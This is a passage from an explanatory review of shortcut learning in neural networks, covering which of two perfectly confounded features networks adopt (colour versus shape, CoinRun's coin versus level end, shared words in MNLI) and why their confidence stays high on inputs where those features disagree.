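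Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off with a different pair of features. Their inputs were lists of 32 bits. Half the bits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half carried a hard one that requires an XOR computation. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. When the easy feature was uninformative, a five-layer network learned to use the hard one. By the time the easy feature agreed with the label 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more reliable.

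### Colour, shape and other visual features

In their main experiments, Hermann and Lampinen trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours. Two of these features always went together in the training images, and either one determined the label. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to decode each feature from its internal activations. Colour was much easier to decode than shape when those two went together, and shape was easier to decode than texture.

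The same order already existed in the untrained networks, where colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture. Training strengthened the leading feature and sometimes made the other one harder to decode than before training, even though that feature also predicted the label perfectly.

This experiment measures which features a network represents, whereas Shah's measures which features affect its output. A network may represent a feature without using it, and Hermann and Lampinen found that neglected features often stayed partly decodable. In the experiments with bits, however, they could decode the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Whether a neglected feature is still available inside a trained network therefore seems to depend on which feature it is.

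In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on DSprites, a collection of plain geometric figures. They made colour, size, shape and orientation vary together, so that each one alone determined which of three labels was correct. They then tested the networks on all combinations of the four features and recorded how often the answers matched each feature. A network that follows only colour matches colour 100% of the time and each of the other features a third of the time, by chance.

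Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a small Vision Transformer from ten random starting points each. All three matched colour nearly 100% of the time. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on everything else, while ResNet-20 also picked up a little of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The transformer result extends the effect to the kind of architecture behind most current large models. When they stopped colour from predicting the label, size became the dominant feature.

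Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. When Scimeca and colleagues confounded ethnicity, gender and age, each with two values, all three networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But no single feature dominated, and none of the three features fully explained the networks' high accuracy on the confounded images. The researchers suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled feature. In natural photographs, even researchers may not know all the concepts that fit the data.

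They also took one network that followed colour and another that followed orientation, and found a continuous path between their weights along which the loss on the confounded data stayed close to zero. Somewhere along this path the network switched from one feature to the other, usually quite abruptly, with no noticeable change in the training loss.

On the path between colour and orientation, the switch came close to the orientation end. Similarly, Scimeca and colleagues disturbed the weights of trained networks and retrained them on confounded data. The larger the disturbance, the more a network that had followed size, shape or orientation moved towards colour, while a network that had followed colour went back to it even after a large disturbance. The researchers conclude that weights that follow colour are far more common than weights that follow orientation. However, a few paths and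 disturbances sample only a small part of the space of possible weights.

### Varying availability while predictive power stays fixed

Colour and shape differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the cause of the preference. Hermann and colleagues change availability directly, using artificial data with two hidden features that each predict the label 90% of the time on their own. They amplify one feature, then measure how much the trained network relies on it and how much the best possible classifier for the same data does. The difference is the network's shortcut bias.

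When the features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear hidden units relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive, and deeper networks had a stronger bias. In images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18 relied more on whichever object covered more pixels. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably.

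Linear models showed little bias in these experiments, whereas the one-layer model in the running example clearly favours the strong feature. This is probably because the features in these experiments predict the label only 90% of the time, so some examples contradict them. The loss then has a single lowest point, which it lacks under perfect confounding, and a linear model can compensate for an amplified feature by giving it a smaller weight.

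Hermann and colleagues also prove a result for very wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using an approximate kernel and assuming little spread within each class. The network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

$$a_1\mu_1 > a_2\mu_2,$$

where $a$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures how far it separates the classes. Predictive power increases with $\mu$, so the rule describes how availability can outweigh it. But the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of their measure, so the theorem gives the direction of the preference and says little about its size.

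### The CoinRun agent

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward, so a confounded feature can affect what the agent appears to pursue. CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a well-known example. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. Only the coin gives reward, but "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward in every training level.

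Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an independent replication with the same outcome.

Success rates can hide this behaviour, because an agent running to the right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later rerun in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come simply from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since the trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right after missing it.

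Langosco and colleagues instead compared how often their trained agents missed the coin with how often an agent would miss it if the coin were invisible. The trained agents missed somewhat less often, so the coin may have had a slight influence. The coin always stood next to a wall in training, so the agents might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. It took further tests to favour "go right" over this explanation.

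Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels broke the confounding and greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. In the replication, scattering the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough. The 100,000 varied levels in the 2023 rerun hadn't helped because the coin was at the end of every one.

Slightly weakening the correlation between the two features isn't always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the reward, a piece of cheese, always lay in the upper right corner. The agents learned to go to the corner, and they kept relying on location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region during training. In another maze, agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line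 blocked the way to it. This agrees with the preference for colour over shape in the image experiments.

### Artificial data and the meaning of "simple"

These experiments use artificial datasets, such as one in which every photograph of a truck has a digit attached, so the results may reflect the datasets more than the networks. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely, and Du concedes that such extreme behaviour may be hard to observe in practice. The datasets are artificial because it is difficult to make two features equally predictive in natural data. But the experiments can't establish how strong the preference is elsewhere, and the experiment with faces suggests that it is weaker.

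Hermann and colleagues ran experiments on Waterbirds, a set of images that combine types of birds with types of background. They kept the bird 99% reliable as a predictor of the label and varied the reliability of the background. As the background became more reliable, accuracy on images where the two disagreed fell much more than it would for an ideal classifier. Accuracy on these images rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took away the background's colour. Since these changes make the background less available, the result supports availability as a cause of the networks' reliance on it. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed the effect as well. The bird and background were not perfectly confounded, though, so the experiments are better evidence for this mechanism than for what happens when two features are.

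The claim that networks prefer simple features is empty if "simple" just means "whatever the network prefers". Shah and colleagues avoid this in their artificial data by measuring each feature's simplicity before any training, as the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. They have no such count for MNIST-CIFAR, where they treat the digit as the simple feature by analogy.

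Scimeca and colleagues measured complexity separately. For each feature in DSprites, they looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn to label the training images by that feature with less than 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while for orientation even 273,000 were not enough. The full ResNet-20 preferred the features in this order. Four features can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect match is unlikely to be chance, but this is only one comparison. The measure also depends on the type of network, and results from the other two networks confirm only that colour comes first.

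Hermann and Lampinen used another measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the outcome of training. They decoded features from an untrained network, and this also correctly predicted which feature the trained network would prefer. However, neither measure ranks features the same way for all images. Their networks preferred shape to texture, while networks trained on ImageNet are known for the opposite preference. A feature's simplicity depends on how it appears in a particular dataset.

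Lim and colleagues' more recent measure calculates availability from a network's kernel. Its value rises with a shortcut's correlation with the label, so it doesn't separate availability from predictive power. On the Waterbirds dataset, it also failed to detect a second shortcut that the network learned later than the first.

Simple features do not always fully replace complex ones. Shah and colleagues started some networks from weights that already relied on 7-slabs, then trained them on data that also contained a linear coordinate. These networks learned to use the linear coordinate but still relied partly on the slabs. When the starting weights were at least half random, the trained networks did not rely on the slabs at all. Developers now often start from pretrained networks, so the features a network already uses could matter as much as the simplicity of the new ones.

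In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that they relied mostly on colour early in training but on the digit later. Smaller training batches reduced the reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. In their framework, however, the intended feature is always right and the shortcut can be wrong, so the late switch to the digit may not occur when both features predict the label perfectly.

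## What the choice depends on

When two concepts are perfectly confounded, the labels provide no basis for preferring either. Training then returns "an arbitrarily chosen predictor" from among those that fit equally well, according to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). The choice is arbitrary in that the labeller's decisions don't determine it, but it needn't be random. In the experiments above, the networks used colour rather than shape in run after run. The choice depends on the amount and form of the data, the network's architecture, the random seed and whatever the network learned beforehand.

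### The amount of data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the labels of $N$ examples to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can transmit a model $p$ that predicts the labels, and then whatever further information the receiver needs to recover them exactly. The total cost in bits is

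$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description. A label to which the model gives a probability of 50% costs one bit, and a label it predicts with certainty costs nothing. On average, the best model is the one that minimises

$$L(p) + N\,D(p),$$

where $D(p)$ is the number of bits per label that the model wastes compared with the true probabilities. The sender pays the first cost once and the second for every example. A complex model $c$ therefore becomes worth its longer description, compared with a simple model $s$, when

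$$N > \frac{L(c) - L(s)}{D(s) - D(c)}.$$

Suppose the complex model predicts every label with certainty but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the simple one. If the simple model is right 75% of the time, it needs about 0.81 extra bits per label, so the complex model gives the shorter total description after about 1,230 examples. If the simple model is right 99% of the time, it needs only 0.08 extra bits per label, and the complex model needs about 12,400 examples to come out shorter. Under perfect confounding, the simple model needs no extra bits per label. That number is the denominator in the formula, so no number of examples is enough to favor the complex model. Marty and colleagues don't discuss this limit, but it follows from their formula.

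To estimate $L(p)$ for a feature, the researchers train networks on larger and larger samples in which only that feature predicts the label. They then add up the extra loss the networks incur on new examples before they have fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if the network learns it from few examples. A feature's description length can therefore change with the architecture, optimiser or starting weights.

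Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training small fully connected networks to say whether a coloured handwritten digit was 5 or more. In one setting, the digit always determined the label and the colour matched the label 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit when they had many. In another setting, the digit predicted the label only 85% of the time. The colour alone did not predict it, but a strip of pixels at the edge of the image showed which colour went with which label, and networks had to memorise 100 different strips to use this cue. Networks with a moderate amount of data relied on the digit, while those with a lot of data relied on the strips. More data can therefore also lead a network away from the intended feature.

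Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually and the theory predicts an abrupt change. The description lengths came from networks of the same type as those being predicted. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature separately is a good guide to which one it uses when both are present, but it doesn't explain why colour is quicker to learn.

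The theory may also explain why Shah's networks kept using a linear coordinate that was uninformative in a tenth of the examples. Relying on that coordinate uses only about 0.1 extra bits per label. Learning a feature that takes 10,000 examples can add up to about 10,000 bits, so it might take 100,000 examples for the savings to offset them. A training set can therefore be large enough for a network to learn a feature but too small for the network to switch to it.

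Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, found a similar break at perfect confounding when they varied the length of training. Their networks predict an event's sound from a list of numbers that stands in for a video. The list encodes which of eight events occurred and which of eight appearances the scene had, but the sound depends only on the event. In training, the appearance matches the event with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise random. In the test, it is always random. The table gives the networks' mean squared error on the test.

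| Training steps | $\rho = 0.80$ | $\rho = 0.95$ | $\rho = 0.99$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.0033 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 | 0.0018 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training removed the shortcut at every correlation below 1, although at 0.99 the network needed thousands of steps. At 1.00, longer training increased the reliance on appearance. The researchers seem to generate new examples for every step, so longer training here probably also means more data. The slow recovery at 0.99 fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's result that a network learns the harder feature more slowly as counterexamples become rarer.

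If only some classes in a data set are confounded, a single network can use a shortcut for those classes and the intended concept for the rest. When Xu and colleagues tied appearance to the event for only four of the eight events, the network's test error was about forty times as large on those four as on the others.

### How easy each feature is to read

Training can select either of two confounded concepts, depending on how clearly each one appears in the inputs. Xu and colleagues kept appearance and event perfectly confounded and varied only the strength of the event's signal. When this signal was a fifth as strong as appearance's, the test error was 263 times the error on the training distribution. When it was four times as strong, the test error was 2.7 times the error on the training distribution. The ratio declined smoothly as the event's signal grew stronger, and the decline barely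 differed between five random seeds.

They got the same result with short clips of moving handwritten digits, in which colour and direction of motion were perfectly confounded. In one version, the digits travelled a long way across clean frames. The network learned to use motion and identified the direction correctly in nearly every test clip where the colour suggested a different one. In the other version, the digits moved less and the frames were noisy. The network relied on colour and got the direction right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

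Both versions had the same labels and the same two candidate rules. Outside the laboratory, recording quality could therefore determine which concept a network learns, even though the person labeling the recordings may never think about this.

### Architecture and size

The type of network can determine both which rule it learns and whether it learns the same one every time. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a hundred copies of each of six types of network on artificial data that fit two rules. Some types followed the same rule in every run, while in others some copies strongly favored one rule and some the other.

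Xu and colleagues found that making a network larger had little effect under perfect confounding. When they increased its size 400-fold, from 2,700 to 1.1 million parameters, the error on decoupled inputs went from 0.173 to 0.184. This isn't surprising, because the small network already fit the training data almost perfectly, so using the other feature would not have improved the larger network's fit. But even the larger network was tiny by current standards, and the inputs were artificial.

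### The random seed

A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with similar in-distribution performance. They worry that these models can behave very differently on other data.

Their simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine this difference but not the two values separately, just as the training data in the running example determine only $2w_1 + w_2$. When the researchers fitted the model by gradient descent, the result depended on their starting guess for $D$. Two fits that matched the early data equally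 well could predict peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

In a second example, D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so the researchers grouped such variants and let each model use different representatives of each group. The models did about equally well on British participants but varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, where the variants presumably go together less reliably. A model's rank in the first population was only weakly correlated with its rank in the second (0.135). The variants in each group are almost perfectly confounded, and here the researchers themselves chose between them at random.

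For deep networks, they trained 50 copies of the image network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test images but on 51% of photographs of the same kinds of object in unusual settings. Some of that disagreement reflects difficulty, because the copies got only about a quarter of the unusual photographs right, and two copies that are both wrong can still give different answers. Pixelation also makes images unfamiliar without separating the concepts that occurred together in training, so these results show that the seed matters but not which concepts the copies followed.

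Experiments on language show the concepts involved more clearly. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times on MNLI, a data set where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. When one sentence in MNLI follows from another, the two tend to share many words, so a model can do well either by analysing the grammar or by looking for shared words. MNLI contains some exceptions, so the two rules don't always give the same answer.

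The test set HANS separates the two rules. One part swaps subject and object, as in "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but it contains the same words.

All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two runs agreed on 93.1% of its questions on average. On the swapped sentences, where guessing would give 50%, they scored from 0% to 66%. The run that scored 0% always went by the shared words. The seed seems to have determined how strongly each run relied on this shortcut, and no run avoided it completely.

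McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that a network is equally likely to reach. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work that supports this. In that work, the runs that did relatively well on the part of HANS with shared words lie in a different basin of the loss from the runs that failed. Further training on the same data would therefore probably not move a run from one group to the other.

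In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found no such variety among eight networks trained from different starting weights on collages of four small pictures. Each collage contained a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle, and any one of them was enough to determine the label. The researchers then tested the networks on collages in which only one picture still matched the label. The best of the eight scored 99.8% when the handwritten digit matched, but only 50.0%, no better than guessing, when the house number or the vehicle did.

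The networks could learn the other pictures. A network trained on data in which only the house number was predictive reached 92.4%, and one trained the same way on the vehicle reached 68.6%. With ordinary training, however, the networks didn't use these features in any run. Teney and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the eight networks to respond to different changes in the image, and a second penalty that kept those changes realistic. After some fine-tuning, the best network for the house number scored 90.9% and the best for the vehicle scored 67.4%.

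This limits what repeated training can reveal. D'Amour and colleagues argue that when identically trained models behave differently on new data, the training procedure must be underspecified. That is reasonable, but an underspecified procedure can also produce models that agree, and D'Amour and colleagues describe their test as conservative. Four concepts fit the collages perfectly, yet all eight networks learned the digit. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that a training set is unambiguous.

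The running example suggests why the seed matters only in some cases. In the two-layer model, both weights $u_1$ and $u_2$ started at 0.01, and the effective weights ended at a ratio of 186:1 in favour of the strong feature. If $u_2$ starts at 0.02 instead, the ratio is still 46:1. The weak feature would determine the label of $(2, -1)$ only if $u_2$ started about sixteen times as large as $u_1$, which is unlikely if both starting values come from the same narrow distribution.

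Now suppose that both features have size 1. The two weights grow at the same rate, so their initial ratio persists throughout training. If one weight starts twice as large as the other, its feature has four times the effective weight. At 99.9% training confidence, the logit on the decoupled input $(1, -1)$ is then 4.14 if the first weight started larger and $-4.14$ if the second did. Two runs whose seeds made different weights larger would agree on every training example but give opposite answers on this input. The handwritten digit in the collages is probably so much easier to learn than the other pictures that no ordinary seed can outweigh the difference, while the rules available to BERT may be closer in difficulty.

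The choice also depends on which part of the network the seed affects. Teney and colleagues studied tumour detection in tissue images from hospitals not included in the training data. Other researchers had trained the whole network from ten different seeds, and accuracy at new hospitals varied widely. When Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one of those networks, accuracy was 68.4% with almost no variation. Adding their first penalty produced a much wider range of accuracies, both above and below 68.4%. The fixed layers already extracted several usable features, but ordinary training of the last layer kept selecting the same ones.

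### Pretraining and prompts

Under the compression theory, pretraining shortens the description of any feature the network has already partly learned, so Marty and colleagues expect a pretrained network to adopt complex features after fewer examples.

Chance events in pretraining can also have lasting effects. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each of several tasks. One task was to decide which person a pronoun refers to. The researchers measured how strongly each model's use of gender as a clue correlated with the actual share of women in each profession. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations. Someone who downloads a pretrained network may therefore inherit a preference that depends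 on its pretraining seed.

Pretraining doesn't reliably favour the concept people have in mind. Xu and colleagues took an image network pretrained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed and trained a small network on top of it to produce a different tone for each handwritten digit. Each digit always had its own colour in training. When the researchers coloured the digits at random, the network produced the right tone only 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

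Large language models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt, without any change to their weights, so any preference they show between two rules must come from their earlier training or from the prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 for such preferences. Each prompt contained 16 texts labelled 0 or 1, and two features matched the labels equally well. For example, every text labelled 1 might be a positive review of a film and every text labelled 0 a negative review of a restaurant. The researchers then asked the models to label 1,200 texts on which the two features disagreed, such as positive reviews of restaurants, and counted how often the answers followed each feature. They repeated this with three different sets of examples.

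Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as topic, review length and final punctuation (a full stop or an exclamation mark). On tasks that involve a question and a passage, or a pair of sentences, the original version, davinci, tended to follow superficial features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 followed the meaning. Si and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002's additional training to follow instructions may have included similar tasks, though the two versions also differed in their pretraining data. Neither version had a clear preference on comments that people had rated for toxicity.

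The result for punctuation shows how much "simple" depends on the learner. A short program can check whether a text ends in an exclamation mark, but no short program can judge sentiment. Punctuation would almost certainly be the easier feature for a network that starts from random weights. A language model, however, has been trained on many opinions and has probably already learned to represent sentiment, so it needs little from the prompt to use it. When researchers say that training picks the simplest concept that fits, they have to mean the simplest for a particular network, given its earlier training. Both versions of GPT-3 are old, so their specific preferences may not carry over to current models.

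Someone who writes examples in a prompt can also say which concept they mean. Si and colleagues tried adding an instruction, explaining each label, replacing 0 and 1 with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", and including examples that fit only one of the two features. These changes often helped, but less when the model already strongly preferred the unintended feature. Without them, text-davinci-002 followed the alternative feature in 30.5% of cases on average. Examples that fit only the alternative feature raised this to 51.6%, an instruction to 54.7% and explanations to 64.3%. For davinci, an instruction to use the alternative feature slightly lowered the figure, from 46.9% to 44.5%.

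## Why confidence stays high where the two concepts disagree

A network that has settled on one of two confounded concepts is usually confident even on inputs where the concepts disagree, mainly because of the loss. When a model can fit its training data perfectly, larger logits always reduce the cross-entropy loss further, and that loss doesn't include inputs where the concepts disagree. The model's confidence on those inputs is therefore a by-product of the confidence it learns on the training data.

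### Logits that keep growing

Training data are linearly separable if some choice of weights lets a linear model classify every example correctly. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss, however large the weights already are, so no finite set of weights minimises it. The loss approaches zero only as the weights go to infinity.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does in this situation. With a small enough step size, the weights after $t$ steps are

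$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets. The direction of $\hat{w}$ is called the max-margin direction, because it keeps the nearest training points as far from the boundary as possible.

In the running example, the shortest vector with $2w_1 + w_2 \geq 1$ is $(2/5, 1/5)$, which has the same 2:1 ratio as before. The logit on the training input $(2,1)$ therefore grows slowly, like $\log t$, so reaching 99.99% confidence takes about ten times as many steps as reaching 99.9%.

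The theorem also implies that the starting weights eventually stop mattering. Suppose the linear model starts at $(0, 4)$, so that it uses only the weak feature and its logit on the decoupled input $(2,-1)$ is $-4$. Training adds multiples of $(2,1)$, so the weights become $(2c, 4+c)$ and that logit becomes $3c - 4$. The model's answer on the decoupled input flips at $c = 4/3$. By then its confidence on the training data has risen from 98% to 99.998%, and the switch from one concept to the other isn't visible in the training loss.

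Soudry and colleagues saw this growth in a real network too. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, for 4,000 passes through the data. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the size of the last layer's weights doubled. The error on validation images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network was more confident in the mistakes it still made. Their theorem predicts this pattern only for linear models and a few restricted networks. Other optimisers, such as Adam, can move the weights in a different direction, but the training loss still has no minimum at finite weights.

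### The confidence on a decoupled input

The running example can now be finished for any pair of feature sizes. Let the strong feature have size $a$ and the weak one size $b$. Starting from zero, the linear model's weights stay proportional to the feature sizes, so they are $ca$ and $cb$ for some growing number $c$. The logit is $c(a^2 + b^2)$ on a training input and $c(a^2 - b^2)$ on a decoupled one. The decoupled logit is therefore always the fraction

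$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

of the training logit. For sizes 2 and 1 the fraction is 3/5, so at 99.9% training confidence the linear model has a confidence of 98.4% on $(2,-1)$. In the two-layer model, where the strong feature supplies nearly the whole logit, the confidence on $(2,-1)$ is 99.9%.

The table gives the confidence on the decoupled input at various stages of training. The two-layer model again starts from effective weights of 0.0001.

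| Confidence in training | One layer, sizes 2 and 1 | Two layers, sizes 2 and 1 | One layer, sizes 1.1 and 1 | Two layers, sizes 1.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78.9% | 89.8% | 55.2% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 94.0% | 99.0% | 60.7% | 89.9% |
| 99.9% | 98.4% | 99.9% | 65.8% | 96.7% |
| 99.9999% | 99.97% | 99.9999% | 78.8% | 99.92% |

If the features have exactly the same size, the fraction is zero and the model gives the decoupled input 50%, however long training lasts. Any difference in size eventually produces full confidence, but a small one can take a very long time. With sizes 1.1 and 1, the linear model needs a training logit of about 48 before it gives the decoupled input 99%. Reaching that logit takes roughly $10^{19}$ times as many steps as reaching 99% on the training examples, so in practice a linear model with two nearly equal features would stay unsure. The second layer removes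 most of this delay, because it turns a 10% difference in size into a large difference in weight.

Stopping training early keeps the model's confidence lower, and there are good reasons to do it in some settings. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study linear models with at least as many effective parameters as examples. When the labels are noisy, gradient descent stopped at the right time approaches the true probabilities as the data grow, while gradient descent run to convergence has an unbounded loss on new data. But the right time in their theorem depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice. In the running example the labels have no noise, so training should never stop if the goal is to match the true probabilities on the training inputs. Stopping at 90% anyway also leaves the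 model less confident on unambiguous inputs.

### What a contradicting feature can do to the logit

The linear model's logit adds up the contributions of its features. On $(2,-1)$, the strong feature adds 5.53 and the weak one subtracts 1.38. The model has no separate output for disagreement between the features, so disagreement affects the logit only to the extent that their contributions cancel.

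Even the linear model's drop from 99.9% to 98.4% doesn't show that the features disagree, because an input on which they agree can produce the same drop. The input $(1.2, 0.6)$ is the training input $(2, 1)$ scaled by 3/5, and both features agree on it. Its logit is 3/5 of the training logit, the same as for the conflicting input, so its confidence is also 98.4%. Confidence alone therefore can't distinguish a weak input whose features agree from a strong one whose features conflict.

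A neglected feature can barely lower the model's confidence. In the two-layer model, the weak feature has a weight of 0.019, and the feature would have to be about 370 times its usual size to lower confidence on the decoupled input to 50%. A feature with zero weight couldn't lower confidence at any size. Shah and colleagues, whose networks behaved the same way, warn that methods that look for data shift by monitoring logits or output probabilities may fail for this reason.

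### Should a learner doubt whenever a feature dissents?

Shah and colleagues compare networks to an ideal in which a network is highly confident only if all predictive features agree. This seems right for a smiling face marked SAD, but as a general rule it would make networks far too uncertain.

Suppose images have 100 features, each of which independently matches the label 99% of the time. All 100 match the label in only about 37% of images. A learner that was unsure whenever the features disagreed would be unsure about nearly two-thirds of images, even though a majority vote would almost never be wrong.

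The training data may also show which feature to rely on. In Waterbirds, the background predicts the type of bird, but the training images include a few waterbirds on land, labelled as waterbirds. If a model has learned from these examples, there is little reason for it to be uncertain about similar images. Disagreement between the features matters much more under perfect confounding, where no training example shows which feature to ignore.

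Even perfect confounding is too broad a condition for doubt, because features can fit the labels by accident. If a learner has 20 labelled examples and considers a million unrelated yes-or-no features, about one will match all 20 labels by chance. The obvious fix is to count only reasonably simple features, as with the green-hat rule. Under this narrower ideal, a learner should doubt its answer when simple features that fit the training data equally well disagree.

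Using all the features is not enough to meet even this ideal. Shah and colleagues describe a classifier for their LMS-5 data that averages 50 smaller classifiers, one for the linear coordinate and one for each slab. They note that small changes to the input would fool it much less easily than the networks they trained, because an attacker would have to change many coordinates at once. Suppose the 50 have equal votes and one votes against the rest. The logit falls by only 4%, so a confidence of 99.9% becomes 99.87%. If the labeller meant that one coordinate, the classifier would be wrong and almost certain. Averaging the votes gives low confidence only when the two sides are nearly balanced, as with the two features of equal size.

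### Confidence at intermediate layers

Measurements on trained networks mostly agree with the small example. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) reports an experiment with coloured digits in which colour perfectly predicted the label during training. An ensemble of three networks was fully confident on nearly all test images, even though its members disagreed with each other.

Even if the final confidence is uninformative, earlier layers might still show something unusual. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) tested this on chest X-rays in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect pneumothorax and added an artificial shortcut to the training images of one class. The shortcut was either faint noise across the image or a small square in a fixed or random place. In the main comparison, the shortcut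 matched the diagnosis perfectly. They then attached a linear classifier, called a probe, to each of many layers and measured how far each probe's probabilities were from 50%.

The network had learned almost nothing except the shortcut. On test images where the shortcut was equally common in both classes, the network trained with the noise or the fixed square detected almost every diseased patient whose image matched the training pattern and almost none of the others. Its ranking of diseased patients above healthy ones was close to chance, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.49 and 0.55. It was still more confident than a network trained on the clean images. The extra confidence appeared in the earliest layers with noise and mainly in the later layers with the squares. Boland and colleagues suggest that noise is a low-level feature that a network can use after very little processing.

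Recognizing this as a warning sign requires a comparison with a second network trained on clean data, and a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no clean version of the data set. High confidence in an early layer could also mean that the task is easy. The published curves average over the test images, so they don't show whether the probes behave differently on the images where the shortcut and the disease disagree.

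Boland and colleagues suppressed the confidence by pushing the probes' outputs towards 50% during training, which reduced the gap in detection rates for the fixed square from 1.00 to 0.11. They got a slightly smaller gap (0.08) and better overall accuracy by training the network to imitate a teacher network trained only on clean images. Both methods used validation images free of the confounding to determine when to stop training, and a developer may not have such images.

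The evidence from real shortcuts is much less clear. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, attached 17 probes to the image part of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and text. For pneumothorax, confidence on patients with the disease rose in the later layers, which they read as consistent with a localised shortcut such as a chest drain. But it rose for diseased patients both with and without a drain, so the rise may reflect the disease itself. Healthy patients with a drain did get higher confidence than those without one, which is better evidence that the drain matters.

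In a second data set, confidence jumped in an early layer, as it might if the model were picking up noise from different X-ray machines. But the test images from one machine included only four patients with pneumothorax, and that machine also printed a letter R in the corner. Pedersen and colleagues say they can't tell from the curves whether the shortcut is diffuse or localised. They also checked five images by eye and found drains in three that the data set listed as having none.

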